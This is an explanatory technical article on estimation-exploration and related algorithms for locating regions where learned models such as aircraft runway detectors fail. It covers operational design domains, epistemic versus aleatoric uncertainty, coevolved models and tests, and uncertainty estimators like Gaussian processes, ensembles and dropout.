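# Estimation-exploration algorithms for finding where a learned model is unreliable

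## What it means for a model to be unreliable in part of its input space

Estimation-exploration algorithms search for the conditions under which a machine-learned model fails. They repeatedly estimate, from the tests run so far, where the model is likely to fail or where its reliability is still unknown, and then use that estimate to choose the next test. Strictly, the name refers to one algorithm, which Bongard and Lipson (2004) built in *Automating Genetic Network Inference with Minimal Physical Experimentation Using Coevolution* to infer the structure of hidden gene networks rather than to test learned models. Here it also covers the wider family of algorithms that work the same way.

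The models discussed here are mostly learned components, meaning parts of a larger system that engineers trained on data instead of writing rules for. One example is a neural network that finds the runway in camera images while an aircraft lands. The network learns to do this from thousands of example images, and its behaviour in conditions missing from those images is an accidental result of training.

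### Conditions, frequencies and averages

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which engineers state in advance that a system should work. Aviation took the idea from the car industry. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) defines the ODD of a runway detector mainly by permitted ranges for six quantities: distance to the runway (0.08 to 3 nautical miles), the vertical and lateral angles of the approach path, and the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. It adds a few non-numerical conditions, such as clear daylight and a fully visible runway.

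Designers can narrow a model's operational design domain (ODD) to the conditions its data cover. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues give the example of a component for the takeoff phase that should cover altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet. There are too few takeoffs from below sea level to learn from, so they restrict the learned model to sea level and above and leave lower altitudes to other parts of the system.

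The operational profile is a probability distribution over the ODD. It describes how often each condition occurs, which ranges alone do not. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) also tested a runway detector in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. They assumed that the glide slope angle follows a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and they gave more weight to short distances, where detection is most important.

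The training distribution, meaning the mix of conditions in the training data, can differ from both. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images in LARD, a public runway dataset, and found that only about 64% lay inside their six ranges.

The usual way to grade a learned component is to average its errors over a held-out test set. If $p(x)$ is the frequency of condition $x$ in that set and $e(x)$ the error rate there, the score is

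$$R = \int p(x)\, e(x)\, dx,$$

so a region contributes its error rate multiplied by its frequency, and a rare region contributes almost nothing however bad it is. Suppose (the numbers are invented) a detector fails on 60% of images taken in low sun and on 1% of all others, and low sun makes up 2% of the test set. Average accuracy comes out at 97.8%. At an airport where low sun makes up 30% of landings, the same detector is right 81% of the time.

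Training tends to produce models that are accurate overall but unreliable on some kinds of input. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that statistical learning reaches a low overall error rate partly by trading performance on rare cases for performance on common ones. Shortcuts make the problem worse. In Waterbirds, a standard image set, most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land, so a network can score well by relying on the background. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports that a normally trained model was 57.3% accurate on the group where it performed worst, and that rebalancing the training data raised this to 80.8%.

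The groups in the Waterbirds dataset are known, so a model can be scored on each one separately. A runway detector has no predefined groups. Dividing each of the six landing parameters into ten intervals gives a million cells. Most of these cells will never be tested individually, which is why the search is adaptive.

### Unfamiliar, uncertain, wrong

People call a model "unreliable" in a region for three reasons. There may be no training data there, as when engineers train a network for aircraft taxiing on morning images and then run it in the afternoon. The model may be uncertain there, meaning that its output probabilities are spread over several answers or that several versions of it disagree. Or it may be wrong there. These conditions often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but any of them can occur alone.

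Foggy images can be unfamiliar to a model without making it wrong or uncertain. Dario and colleagues trained their detector on clear images, then added synthetic fog to the test images. In the heaviest fog, the detector was right on about 71% of them. A monitor that compared simple image properties, such as brightness and saturation, with those of the training images flagged about 95% as unfamiliar. A second monitor flagged only 17%. It checked whether the values in the network's last layer resembled those behind its correct detections, which is a rough proxy for the network's uncertainty. Combining these figures suggests that about 58% of the foggy images looked unfamiliar, produced typical last-layer values and were handled correctly.

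Classifiers are often uncertain about ordinary photographs, even ones from the same source as their training data. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, contains many pictures that show objects from more than one of its classes, and for many of these more than one answer would be right. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that classifiers trained on ImageNet are much less certain about these pictures than about others in the collection.

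Errors that come with no other warning sign should worry a tester most. The runway detector got 20% of the images in its normal test set wrong. Dario and colleagues then rejected every image that lay outside the six ranges, looked unfamiliar or produced unusual values in the last layer. Images that passed all three checks but were still handled wrongly made up 10.5% of the test set. Because the checks also rejected many images that the detector had handled correctly, the error rate among the images that passed was about 18%, only slightly lower than the original 20%. Better checks would presumably catch more errors than these simple ones, but even perfect detection of unfamiliar images leaves some errors uncaught. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated such a detector in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, and it missed more than 7% of a classifier's errors in the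 median experiment with unseen kinds of object. It did worse with brightened, blurred or pixelated images. One of their networks misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on.

A model can also be unreliable in several of these ways at once. As Li and colleagues note, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane happens to share the features that separate the two animals. The model is then wrong in a region where it has no data, and its uncertainty does not reflect this.

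"No training data" is also a vague notion. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, and no step clearly separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. With named parameters, a tester can count the training examples in each cell, but only for parameters that somebody recorded. The LARD records don't include weather, so a foggy image and a clear one taken from the same point fall in the same cell. Kaakai and colleagues call such data "novelty", meaning data that falls within the ODD only because the ODD's description lacks a parameter that would have excluded it.

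For a safety argument, the model's failures matter most. Missing data and uncertainty can suggest where the model may fail, but a search guided only by them will miss errors the model makes confidently on inputs similar to its training data.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Uncertainty comes in two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise, such as a blurred sensor, inconsistent human labels, or a car hidden behind a truck. More data of the same kind would not reduce it.

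A standard way to separate them uses several plausible versions of the model, for instance networks trained from different random starting points. Write $\theta$ for a version and $H$ for entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Then

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x, \theta))\big] + I(y; \theta).$$

The left side is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The average uncertainty of the individual versions represents the aleatoric part. The mutual information, $I$, measures how much the versions disagree and represents the epistemic part. If two networks both give a 50% chance that a runway is in view, the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one network gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50% and the total is still one bit, but about 0.92 bits are epistemic.

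Testers need to distinguish these two sources of uncertainty because they have different remedies. New training data may help when networks disagree for lack of data, but an ambiguous image requires a better sensor or a narrower operational design domain. A search that targets total uncertainty can waste tests on ambiguous images.

Uncertainty does not split into aleatoric and epistemic parts as cleanly as the formula suggests. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two-way view, as researchers commonly use it, contradicts itself. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, raises a sharper problem for testing. In one example, all the training data comes from region A, where the labels are coin flips, while every label in region B equals a hidden bit that has no effect on A. A million more examples from A would not reveal the bit, but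 one from B would. Whether data reduces epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on where the data comes from, which is a fair argument for choosing tests deliberately instead of collecting more of the usual kind. Young also proves that disagreement between networks can shrink to zero while the real epistemic uncertainty stays the same, so low disagreement is weak evidence that a region is safe.

### Whose uncertainty guides the search

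The uncertainty discussed so far is component uncertainty, which is the uncertainty in the learned component's own output, such as the runway detector's estimate of where the runway is. Many search methods rely instead on surrogate uncertainty. They fit a surrogate, a statistical model that needs little compute, to predict whether the component fails under given test conditions (say, distance and glide slope). Surrogate uncertainty is the uncertainty in that prediction for a test nobody has run.

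Surrogate uncertainty can be low where a component fails and high where it works. Suppose the detector misses the runway in all twenty simulated landings at a distance of four miles, and is confident each time that no runway is in view. Component uncertainty is low there, and so is surrogate uncertainty, because the surrogate predicts failure from twenty consistent results. At one mile with a steep approach, where nobody has run a test, surrogate uncertainty is high even if the detector is confident and correct.

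The two uncertainties also behave differently during testing. The component stays fixed, unlike in active learning, where data are chosen to retrain the model, so its uncertainty for a given input doesn't change. The surrogate's uncertainty falls as results come in. However, a tester can compute the component's uncertainty without knowing the right answer, whereas the surrogate can be trained only on graded tests. Moss and colleagues use only the surrogate and treat the detector as a black box, so they need no access to its internals.

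Using the model under test, f, as its own surrogate saves effort, but the search then misses f's confident errors because the surrogate "can never disagree with f" (*Active Testing*, 2021).

### The general loop

Details vary a great deal, but most methods in the family follow the same loop:

1. Run a few initial tests, spread over the ODD or drawn at random, and record for each condition $x$ whether the component failed.
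2. Estimate, for untested conditions, how likely failure is and how uncertain that estimate is. Some methods use component uncertainty here, some a surrogate, some both.
3. Choose the next test with an acquisition function, a score for every candidate condition. The score may favour conditions where the surrogate is unsure, conditions close to the predicted failure boundary (the border between working and failing), or conditions that the operational profile makes likely.
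4. Run the test and grade the result.
5. Add the result to the record, update the estimate and return to step 3.
6. Stop when the budget runs out or when new tests no longer change the estimate much.

The simplest space to choose tests from is a short list of named parameters, each with a range. Moss and colleagues, for example, searched glide slopes from 1 to 7 degrees and distances from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. Without such parameters, a method needs a pool of existing inputs or a way to generate new ones.

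Running a test requires a simulator or a labeller. Moss and colleagues used the flight simulator X-Plane, which turns each pair of numbers into an image. A simulator also allows tests that would be too dangerous to fly, but its images differ from real ones, so the failures may differ too. With a pool of real inputs, the main expense is labelling, and *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) describes the usual assumption that this cost is much larger than all the others.

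Whether a region of input space counts as a failure region can depend on how failure is defined. Moss and colleagues counted only missed runways as failures. Dario and colleagues counted an image as a failure if the model missed a runway or detected one that wasn't there. They accepted a detection only if the predicted and true boxes overlapped by at least 70%, rather than the customary 50%.

The output depends on the method, but the record of tests always includes any failures the search found, which are actual failures of the component in the simulator or on the labelled data. The fitted surrogate predicts the results for untested conditions. Using an operational profile as well, Moss and colleagues could identify the most likely of the observed failures and estimate how often the detector would fail over its whole operating range.

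## The original algorithm: evolving models and tests against each other

Bongard and Lipson built the estimation-exploration algorithm for system identification, the task of working out how a hidden system operates from the outputs it gives for chosen inputs. The hidden system might be a network of genes or a robot with unknown damage. Testing such a system can be slow, expensive or harmful to it, so the aim is to learn as much as possible from a few tests.

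### The cycle

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones with small random changes, and drops the worse ones. The algorithm alternates between two such searches, one for models of the system and one for tests to run on it. Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests*, apply it to four problems. In its basic form the cycle runs as follows:

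1. Run a random test on the system and record the output.
2. Evolve models, scoring each one by how well it reproduces all the results recorded so far. This is the estimation phase.
3. Evolve tests, scoring each one by how much the best models disagree about its outcome. This is the exploration phase.
4. Run the most divisive test on the real system, add the result to the record, and return to step 2.

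The cycle ends when a model is accurate enough or the budget runs out. A typical score for a model after $n$ tests is its average error,

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |t_j - m_j|,$$

where $t_j$ is the system's output in test $j$ and $m_j$ is the model's. This error covers only the tests run so far. A model can do well on them and still be wrong about the system, and the purpose of step 3 is to find the tests that would expose it.

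Step 3 needs models that fit the record but differ from each other. In the simplest version, the model population consists of two groups that never mix, and step 3 uses the best model from each. Models that shared an ancestor might agree merely because they were related.

Searches that evolve two populations against each other often cycle, because each side adapts to the other's latest members and loses older abilities. The estimation-exploration algorithm largely avoids this because the real system stays the same and every model has to fit the old results as well as the new ones.

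### A small example

In an invented example, a hidden system turns one number into another. Two tests have shown that 0 gives 0 and 1 gives 1. Three candidate models fit both results: A is $y = x$, B is $y = x^2$ and C is $y = x^3$. Three tests are available, and the variance of the three predictions measures the models' disagreement.

| Test | A predicts | B predicts | C predicts | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
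| $x = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.02 |
| $x = -1$ | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.89 |
| $x = 2$ | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6.22 |

For $x = 2$ the average prediction is 4.67, and the variance is $[(2-4.67)^2 + (4-4.67)^2 + (8-4.67)^2]/3 \approx 6.22$. This is the highest score, so the algorithm runs that test. If the system returns 4, the result rules out A and C. The test at −1 might have ruled out only B, since A and C make the same prediction there. At 0.5 all three predictions differ, but they are so close that a small measurement error could hide the difference.

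Model B has survived, but it may still be wrong. The formula $y = x^2 + x(x-1)(x-2)$ also fits all three results, and the next estimation phase might find it. At $x = 3$ this formula gives 15 and B gives 9, so $x = 3$ would be a good next test.

Seung and colleagues had already proposed choosing tests by disagreement in 1992. In their method, query by committee, a learning algorithm requests the label of the example on which a set of learners disagrees most. Bongard and Lipson (2005) credit that work in *Active Coevolutionary Learning of Deterministic Finite Automata* but point out that it did not explain how to produce learners that are accurate yet different, or the examples on which they disagree. They use evolution to produce both.

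When the search finds no test on which the models disagree, the models may all be correct. The search may also have missed such a test, or some part of the system may not affect the output of any available test. A tester cannot tell which is the case from the models' agreement alone.

### Learning a grammar

The clearest comparison with random testing comes from grammar induction. The hidden system is a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string of symbols, moves from one internal state to another as it reads, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. A test is a string. If $a$ is the share of models that accept it, the disagreement score is

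$$1 - 2\left|\tfrac{1}{2} - a\right|,$$

which is 0 when the models all agree and 1 when they split evenly.

Bongard and Lipson generated 30 random automata with ten states each and ran three methods 40 times on each automaton. An ordinary evolutionary search started with the correct answers for all 1,024 binary strings of length ten. Another method followed the estimation-exploration cycle but picked its strings at random. The full algorithm picked strings for which its two best models gave different outputs.

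On 21 of the 30 automata, the full algorithm reached a perfect model, correct on all 1,024 strings, with fewer tests than random picking needed. There was no significant difference on the other nine. The full algorithm could succeed with about 200 tests, a fifth of what the ordinary search had been given. The ordinary search always reached a perfect model with less computation than the cycle with randomly picked strings. Working in rounds therefore did not help by itself, and the gain came from the choice of strings.

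A larger experiment covered 3,720 automata with 4 to 32 states and gave the chosen-string and random-string versions equal numbers of tests. Choosing the strings produced perfect models more often. In one run on an eight-state automaton, Bongard and Lipson got a perfect model after 93 chosen strings, while random strings never produced one.

On automata that give one answer much more often than the other, the chosen strings produced the rarer answer more often than random strings did, although the score doesn't reward rare answers. This is the most useful finding for anyone looking for failures, because a learned component that seldom fails presents the same problem, with failure as the rare answer. One standard test language, for example, accepts only 2.4% of binary strings, so a tester would need about 4,167 random strings to collect 100 accepted ones. Once the record holds a few rare answers,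 the models become roughly right about where they occur. When the models disagree about a string, some of them predict the rare answer, so that string is more likely to produce it than a random one.

The size of the benefit is harder to estimate. On an eight-state automaton that accepted about 10% of strings, the algorithm reached 93% accuracy from 204 strings. Evidence-driven state merging, then among the best methods for learning automata, reached 62% from the same number of random strings. But the two methods also build their models differently, so the choice of strings may explain only part of the gap.

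### Gene networks and robots

The other early experiments are often cited for the same algorithm, but they did not choose tests by disagreement.

In the gene experiments, a test set the starting concentrations of the genes' products, and the output was their concentrations some time later. A final concentration of zero or the maximum is not very informative, because many networks would produce it. The algorithm therefore selected tests whose predicted outputs lay between these extremes. In 2004 Bongard and Lipson ran it on 40 simulated networks of five or ten genes, with 100 tests per run. It outperformed random testing only on the ten-gene networks in which all ten genes regulated each gene. A repetition in 2005 with 80 networks showed the same pattern. The algorithm ran 55 tests in that study and the random version ran 56, so the benefit was a more accurate model from about the same number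 of tests. In small or sparse networks, random tests already gave informative outputs, so selecting tests did not improve the results.

In the robot experiments, each test was a controller, a set of 68 connection strengths for the small neural network that moved a four-legged robot. The candidate models were versions of a robot simulator, and the target robots were also simulated. In each cycle, the algorithm evolved the controller that walked farthest in the current best simulator, ran it on the target robot, and adjusted the simulator until it reproduced the target robot's sensor readings.

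One target differed from the initial simulator in the masses of its nine body parts and the delays of its eight sensors. With the algorithm, the target walked as far after 20 tests as it did after 600 tests when Bongard and Lipson evolved controllers directly on it. The algorithm estimated most of the sensor delays accurately but the masses poorly, so the simulator could be useful despite being wrong in places.

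Damage recovery worked in the same way. Bongard and Lipson tried 13 situations, including failed sensors, a broken-off lower leg and a sloping floor, with ten tests for each. In ten of the 13, the robot walked significantly farther on the tenth test than on the first. With the broken leg, evolution directly on the robot reached only half the distance after about 1,500 tests. This is a large reduction in tests, but it was not measured against random testing. Most of the benefit probably came from moving the search into a simulator and keeping that simulator up to date.

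### When the hardest tests teach nothing

Always running the most divisive test can backfire. Suppose the system in the small example returns 30 at $x = 2$. The models predicted 2, 4 and 8, so all of them are badly wrong. C has the smallest error only because it predicts the largest number, which is no reason to think its form is right. After many such results, every model scores about equally badly, so selection can't favor the better ones. Researchers call this disengagement, and it wastes the tests.

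Zykov, Bongard and Lipson, in *Co-evolutionary Variance Can Guide Physical Testing in Evolutionary System Identification*, fitted linear equations to a simulated double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic. Over eight cycles, the models' error on the recorded tests rose sharply while their true accuracy did not improve. In an experiment with a different system, they evolved models on one test and then tried each of 500 random tests as the second, restoring the original models each time. The tests on which the models had disagreed most tended to leave them with the largest errors. Disagreement is therefore a sign that a test is difficult as well as informative.

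The remedy is to control how hard the tests are. *'Managed Challenge' Alleviates Disengagement in Co-evolutionary System Identification* (Bongard and Lipson, 2005) adds a "test bank" to the cycle. After each estimation phase, the algorithm checks whether the best model's error is below a threshold $\varepsilon$. If it isn't, the algorithm moves the newest test and its result into the bank, and the models don't have to explain them until they return to the record. The algorithm then tries adding each banked test back to the record. If the best model's error stays below $2\varepsilon$ with one of them included, that test returns permanently and the models evolve again, with no new test on the real system. Otherwise, the algorithm starts searching for a new test.

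They tried the bank on a system described by two linked differential equations. Each test was a pair of starting values, scored by the variance of the ten best models' predictions of the final values. They compared random and chosen tests, each with and without the bank, in 60 runs per combination. When the algorithm had to find the equations themselves, chosen tests with the bank produced significantly more accurate models than any other combination, and needed fewer tests. When it was given the equations except for five numbers, the bank made the results more consistent but did not significantly change their average accuracy. Random testing put few tests in the bank because random tests were mostly easy.

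Zykov and colleagues also tried a roll-back procedure. If a test makes the models' error grow, the procedure restores the earlier models, stores the test, and looks for one that causes less disagreement, for example half as much. For finding equations, they used a simpler control that, after a failure, searched less hard for tests that the models disagree on. They found that this needed only slightly fewer tests than random testing over 30 runs, and so did choosing tests with no such control. Even within one group's experiments, the benefit of chosen tests thus ranges from none in small gene networks to a clear advantage for most automata.

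This work led to a general method for inferring a system's equations from observations, which Bongard and Lipson (2007) presented in *Automated reverse engineering of nonlinear dynamical systems*. Later, Schmidt, Vallabhajosyula and colleagues applied a similar approach to metabolic networks, designing experiments to decide between several candidate models.

### Choosing how to compare model and system

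Every step of the algorithm depends on a measure of how far a model's output is from the system's. This is easy to measure for automata, whose answers either match or don't, but hard for robots. Two almost identical legged robots running the same controller soon fall out of step, so comparing their sensors reading by reading would give a nearly perfect simulator a poor score. Bongard and Lipson instead used a measure based on rolling averages of the readings.

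In the experiments with differential equations, a model's error on a test was its largest error at any moment, rather than its average over the two seconds. A model that missed a short, tall spike in the output could still have a low average error. Using the maximum meant that the models had to reproduce the spikes first.

Choosing the threshold $\varepsilon$ also takes judgement. Bongard and Lipson set it at 0.1 for finding the parameters of known equations and at 1 for finding the equations themselves, where errors were larger. Too low a threshold would have sent every test to the bank, and the models would have learned little. Bongard and Lipson had no systematic way to set the threshold and had not checked how sensitive the results were to it. Someone testing a learned component must also decide how large an error counts as a failure, as with the 70% overlap rule for runway detections.

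### From a hidden system to a fixed model

These experiments produce a model of something hidden, whereas someone testing a learned component already has a model and wants to know where it is wrong. A robot-learning method from 1991 comes closer to that aim.

In *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, Thrun and Moller trained one network to predict what would happen when a simulated robot moved around a room with an obstacle. They trained a second network, the "competence map", to predict the first network's error for any position and action. After each move, the competence map trained on the latest error. It also trained on a few random pairs of position and action as if the error there were as large as possible, so regions the robot had not visited for a while gradually came to count as unknown again. The robot favoured actions with high predicted error, balancing this against reaching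 its goal.

With deliberate exploration, the prediction error fell to 0.4% of its starting value after 15,000 runs, with 4,000 crashes. Heading for the goal without deliberate exploration reduced the error to 0.7% over the same number of runs, with 11,000 crashes. Random exploration reduced it to 2.5% and crashed in 9,993 of 10,000 runs, though it had a third fewer runs to learn from. Thrun and Moller acknowledge that their method tries to explore nearly the whole space, which is impractical when the space is large.

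The competence map estimates where a model is wrong, which is what a tester wants to know, but it was still meant to improve that model. Disagreement has to be used differently when the component being tested is fixed. In the original algorithm, a test chosen because the models disagree about its result removes that disagreement, because the models that predicted wrongly are eliminated. Testing a fixed component does not change its own uncertainty, so a search that always went where that uncertainty is highest would keep returning to nearly the same conditions.

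The solution is to treat the learned component as the hidden system and whether it fails as the output of a test. Surrogates, which are models that predict failure using little compute, replace the candidate models. Suppose a runway detector works at one mile and fails at four, and three surrogates put the failure boundary at 2, 2.5 and 3.5 miles. All three predict success at 1.5 miles, so a test there scores 0. At 3 miles, two predict failure and one predicts success, so a test there scores 2/3. Success at 3 miles would rule out the surrogates with boundaries at 2 and 2.5 miles, while failure would rule out the one at 3.5.

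To locate failures, these surrogates only need to predict outcomes, so they can be much simpler than the neural network they describe, though they won't explain why it fails. Bongard and Lipson distinguish a model that reproduces a system's outputs from one that also has the right internal structure. For example, automata with different structures can give identical answers to every string.

Disagreement is also no longer a sufficient reason to choose a test. A model builder gains little from a test whose outcome every model predicts correctly, but a safety tester may still want to run it to confirm a predicted failure or measure its severity. The tester also cares more about conditions that are common in the operational profile, whereas the original algorithm gives every result equal weight. The value of very hard tests changes too, because a condition in which the component always fails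 is an important discovery if it lies inside the ODD. The tester learns little from a failure outside the ODD, such as one on a completely black image. Some later evolutionary methods drop the candidate models and search for failing tests directly.

In both settings, the method is weakest at the start. On lopsided automata, the algorithm improved only after its early, mostly random tests had turned up a few rare answers. If a component fails in one condition out of a million, it will almost certainly pass all the initial tests. Every surrogate may then predict success everywhere, leaving no test on which they disagree.

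## Estimating where a model is uncertain

An estimator of component uncertainty takes an input and returns a number that should be high where the learned component is unreliable. A tester can use it to rank millions of candidate conditions before grading any tests. Some common estimators measure how far an input lies from the training data, others measure how much several versions of the model disagree, and one estimates the error directly.

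### Gaussian process variance

A Gaussian process is a statistical model of an unknown function. It treats the function's values at different points as jointly normal, and a kernel $k(x, x')$ sets how strongly the values at two points are correlated. The squared-exponential kernel, a common choice, is

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{(x - x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where the length $\ell$ is roughly the distance over which the function can change much. After observations at a set of points $X$, the remaining variance at a new point is

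$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,[K + s^2 I]^{-1}\,k(X,x),$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values between the observed points and $s^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise.

With a length of 1 and a single noise-free observation at 0, the formula reduces to $\sigma^2(x) = 1 - \exp(-x^2)$. The variance is 0 at the observation, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2, where the observation has almost no effect. A second observation at $x = 2$ would lower the variance at $x = 1$ from 0.63 to 0.35.

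The formula for a Gaussian process's predictive variance doesn't include the observed values. With a fixed kernel, the variance at a point between two observations is the same whether both equal 5 or one is 5 and the other 500. The variance therefore measures coverage, meaning how close the data are, rather than error. In practice, people usually fit the kernel's length and scale to the data, so the observed values affect the variance indirectly, but a single fitted length still applies to the whole input space.

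A Gaussian process gives misleading variances when its kernel doesn't suit the function. In *DEUP*, Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) fitted a Gaussian process to points between 0 and 0.5 and between 1.5 and 2. In the gap, the true function ran well outside the band of one standard deviation. They then added five points and fitted a second Gaussian process, whose standard deviation was almost zero everywhere. That standard deviation would not have directed a search to the gap.

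The computation for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of observations, so twice the data takes eight times the work. It also relies on distances between inputs, which mean little for raw images. One way around both problems is to replace the final layer of a neural network with a Gaussian process. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks that predict the airflow over a car or the deformation of its body in a crash. The Gaussian process compares the network's internal features for a new input with a limited number of learned reference points instead of the full training set, and a single pass gives both the prediction and its variance. However, if the network maps an unfamiliar car shape to features that resemble those of familiar ones, the distance is small and the variance stays low.

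### Why networks can be confident far from their data

A classifier's output probabilities are the estimate of its uncertainty that takes the least computation, but they can be badly wrong away from the training data. Suppose a classifier has one input, its training data lie between −1 and 1, and it has learned the probability $1/(1+e^{-2x})$ for one of two classes. It gives 88% at $x = 1$ and 99.995% at $x = 5$, where it has no data. Its confidence increases with distance from the class boundary. This is reasonable near the data, because the boundary usually runs where the two classes overlap, but where there is no data, the boundary's position is mostly a by-product of the type of model.

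*Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS* (Gu and Easwaran, 2019) describes a classifier that used two distance sensors to predict whether a wall-following robot was turning sharply right. Its training examples covered only a small part of the possible readings. The classifier was almost 100% accurate on those examples but 66% accurate on the test examples, and it was very confident across regions where it had no training examples.

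For predicting numbers, engineers often give the network a second output, its own estimate of the variance. Training then minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}$$

averaged over the training data, where $\mu(x)$ is the predicted value and $y$ the true one. This teaches the network how noisy the data are. Where there are no data, nothing constrains the second output. In a small experiment in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg, 2022), it settled at a constant but arbitrary level outside the training region.

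Segonne and colleagues address this by training the variance where there are no data. Their algorithm copies the training inputs and moves each copy in small steps towards lower data density. At these "pseudo-inputs", it trains the predicted variance towards a high value chosen in advance. It can do this after the network has learned to predict $\mu(x)$, so the predictions don't suffer. Pseudo-inputs close to the training data were enough to produce the desired variance further out as well, so the algorithm doesn't have to fill the whole space with them, which would be impossible. The method needs a decent estimate of the data's density, and the variance it gives far from the data is high by design rather than based on errors measured there.

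### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble avoids relying on a single network's account of itself. Engineers train $M$ networks with the same architecture from different random starting weights, and usually with the data in a different order. The ensemble's prediction is the average $\mu(x)$, and its epistemic uncertainty is the variance

$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(f_m(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2.$$

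If five networks predict 10, 10, 11, 12 and 12, their average is 11 and their variance is 0.8, whether the true value is 11 or 20.

An ensemble of $M$ models takes $M$ times as much compute to train and run as a single model. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) compares every subset of an eight-member ensemble on 255 tabular datasets. Four members gave about 85% of the improvement from all eight. Adding more mostly made the result depend less on which members were included.

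Adding networks to an ensemble does not help reveal an error that they all make. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which make the output piecewise linear, so beyond the training data each network continues in a straight line. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) trained an ensemble of these networks to predict a quantity that falls with the square of the distance from a centre. At distances outside the training range, all the networks extrapolated in the same direction. They barely disagreed, although the error was 2.42, which the paper calls "consensus without competence". Building the exact distance into the networks kept the error near 0.05 at new angles, but at new distances the error rose to 4.88 and disagreement was still not a reliable warning.

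An ensemble can also be overconfident inside its training range. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, 2026), ten networks predicted how a steel bumper beam deforms when it hits a barrier. The networks learned from 85 simulated crashes that differed only in two sheet thicknesses, and Chavare tested them on five more. If the ensemble were well calibrated, a band of two standard deviations on either side of its average prediction would contain the true displacement about 95% of the time. The band contained it at 42.2% of the time steps overall, and at only 5% in one crash.

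Nine of Chavare's ten networks were nearly interchangeable, with errors of about 2.5% and the same bias. The tenth trained badly and had an error of 6.7%. In three of the crashes, its odd predictions provided most of the useful warning by widening the band enough to raise coverage to between 65% and 67%.

### Dropout sampling

Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty using a single network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units, normally only during training, to prevent overfitting. If engineers leave dropout on after training and run the same input through the network many times, the predictions vary. Their variance, calculated as for an ensemble, is the uncertainty estimate. This takes one training run and perhaps 50 passes for each prediction. The network must already contain dropout layers, which many modern networks don't.

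The result depends heavily on how many units are switched off, because the variance collapses if there are too few and the predictions get worse if there are too many. Chavare used a variant in which each layer learns what fraction of its units to switch off. Its uncertainty band contained the true value at every time step in all five crashes. It trained in about a quarter of the time the ensemble took, on a slower processor. However, its band was nearly twice as wide as the ensemble's (13.8 millimetres against 7.7), and its predictions were less accurate, with an average error of 4.5% against 2.9%.

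Chavare concludes that ensembles don't deserve their reputation as the best available method, at least for smooth problems with few parameters. That ranking rests on only five test crashes and one measured point on the beam. On photographs the ranking is reversed. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compares several estimators on an image classifier, and ordinary ensembles did best on normal images, corrupted images and images from a different collection. With dropout, heavy corruption reduced the classifier's accuracy from 94% to 58% and widened the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 2 percentage points to 25.

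Dropout variance measures how much a network's output changes when units are dropped. Neither dropout variance nor ensemble disagreement compares the input with the training data, so neither is guaranteed to rise on unfamiliar inputs. Whether they do is an empirical question for each network.

### Distance, density and activation coverage

Some estimators compare an input with the training data. The simplest returns the distance from the input to the nearest training example, or the density of training examples around it. This takes little compute when the input is a few named parameters, but someone has to put those parameters on a common scale, for example by deciding how many degrees of glide slope count as much as one mile of distance.

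Gu and Easwaran's estimator is a decision tree that divides the input space into boxes with plenty of training data and boxes with little. The tree tries to separate the real training examples from imaginary ones spread evenly over the space. Generating those would be hopeless with many parameters, but the tree only needs to know how many fall in each box, and that number is proportional to the box's volume. At each step it chooses the split that leaves the two kinds of point least mixed, as measured by the Gini index,

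$$G = 2q(1-q),$$

where $q$ is the share of real examples in a box.

In an invented example, a parameter runs from 0 to 10, and there are 100 real examples, all between 0 and 2, and 100 imaginary ones. Before any split, $q$ is 0.5 and $G$ is 0.5. A split at 2 puts 100 real and 20 imaginary examples on the left, where $G$ is 0.28, and 80 imaginary ones on the right, where $G$ is 0. The weighted average of $G$ falls to 0.17, so this is a good split, and the right-hand box gets a low score. In Gu and Easwaran's experiments, models had higher error rates on average in the low-scoring boxes. Each box is a set of parameter ranges, so an engineer can easily see where to collect more data.

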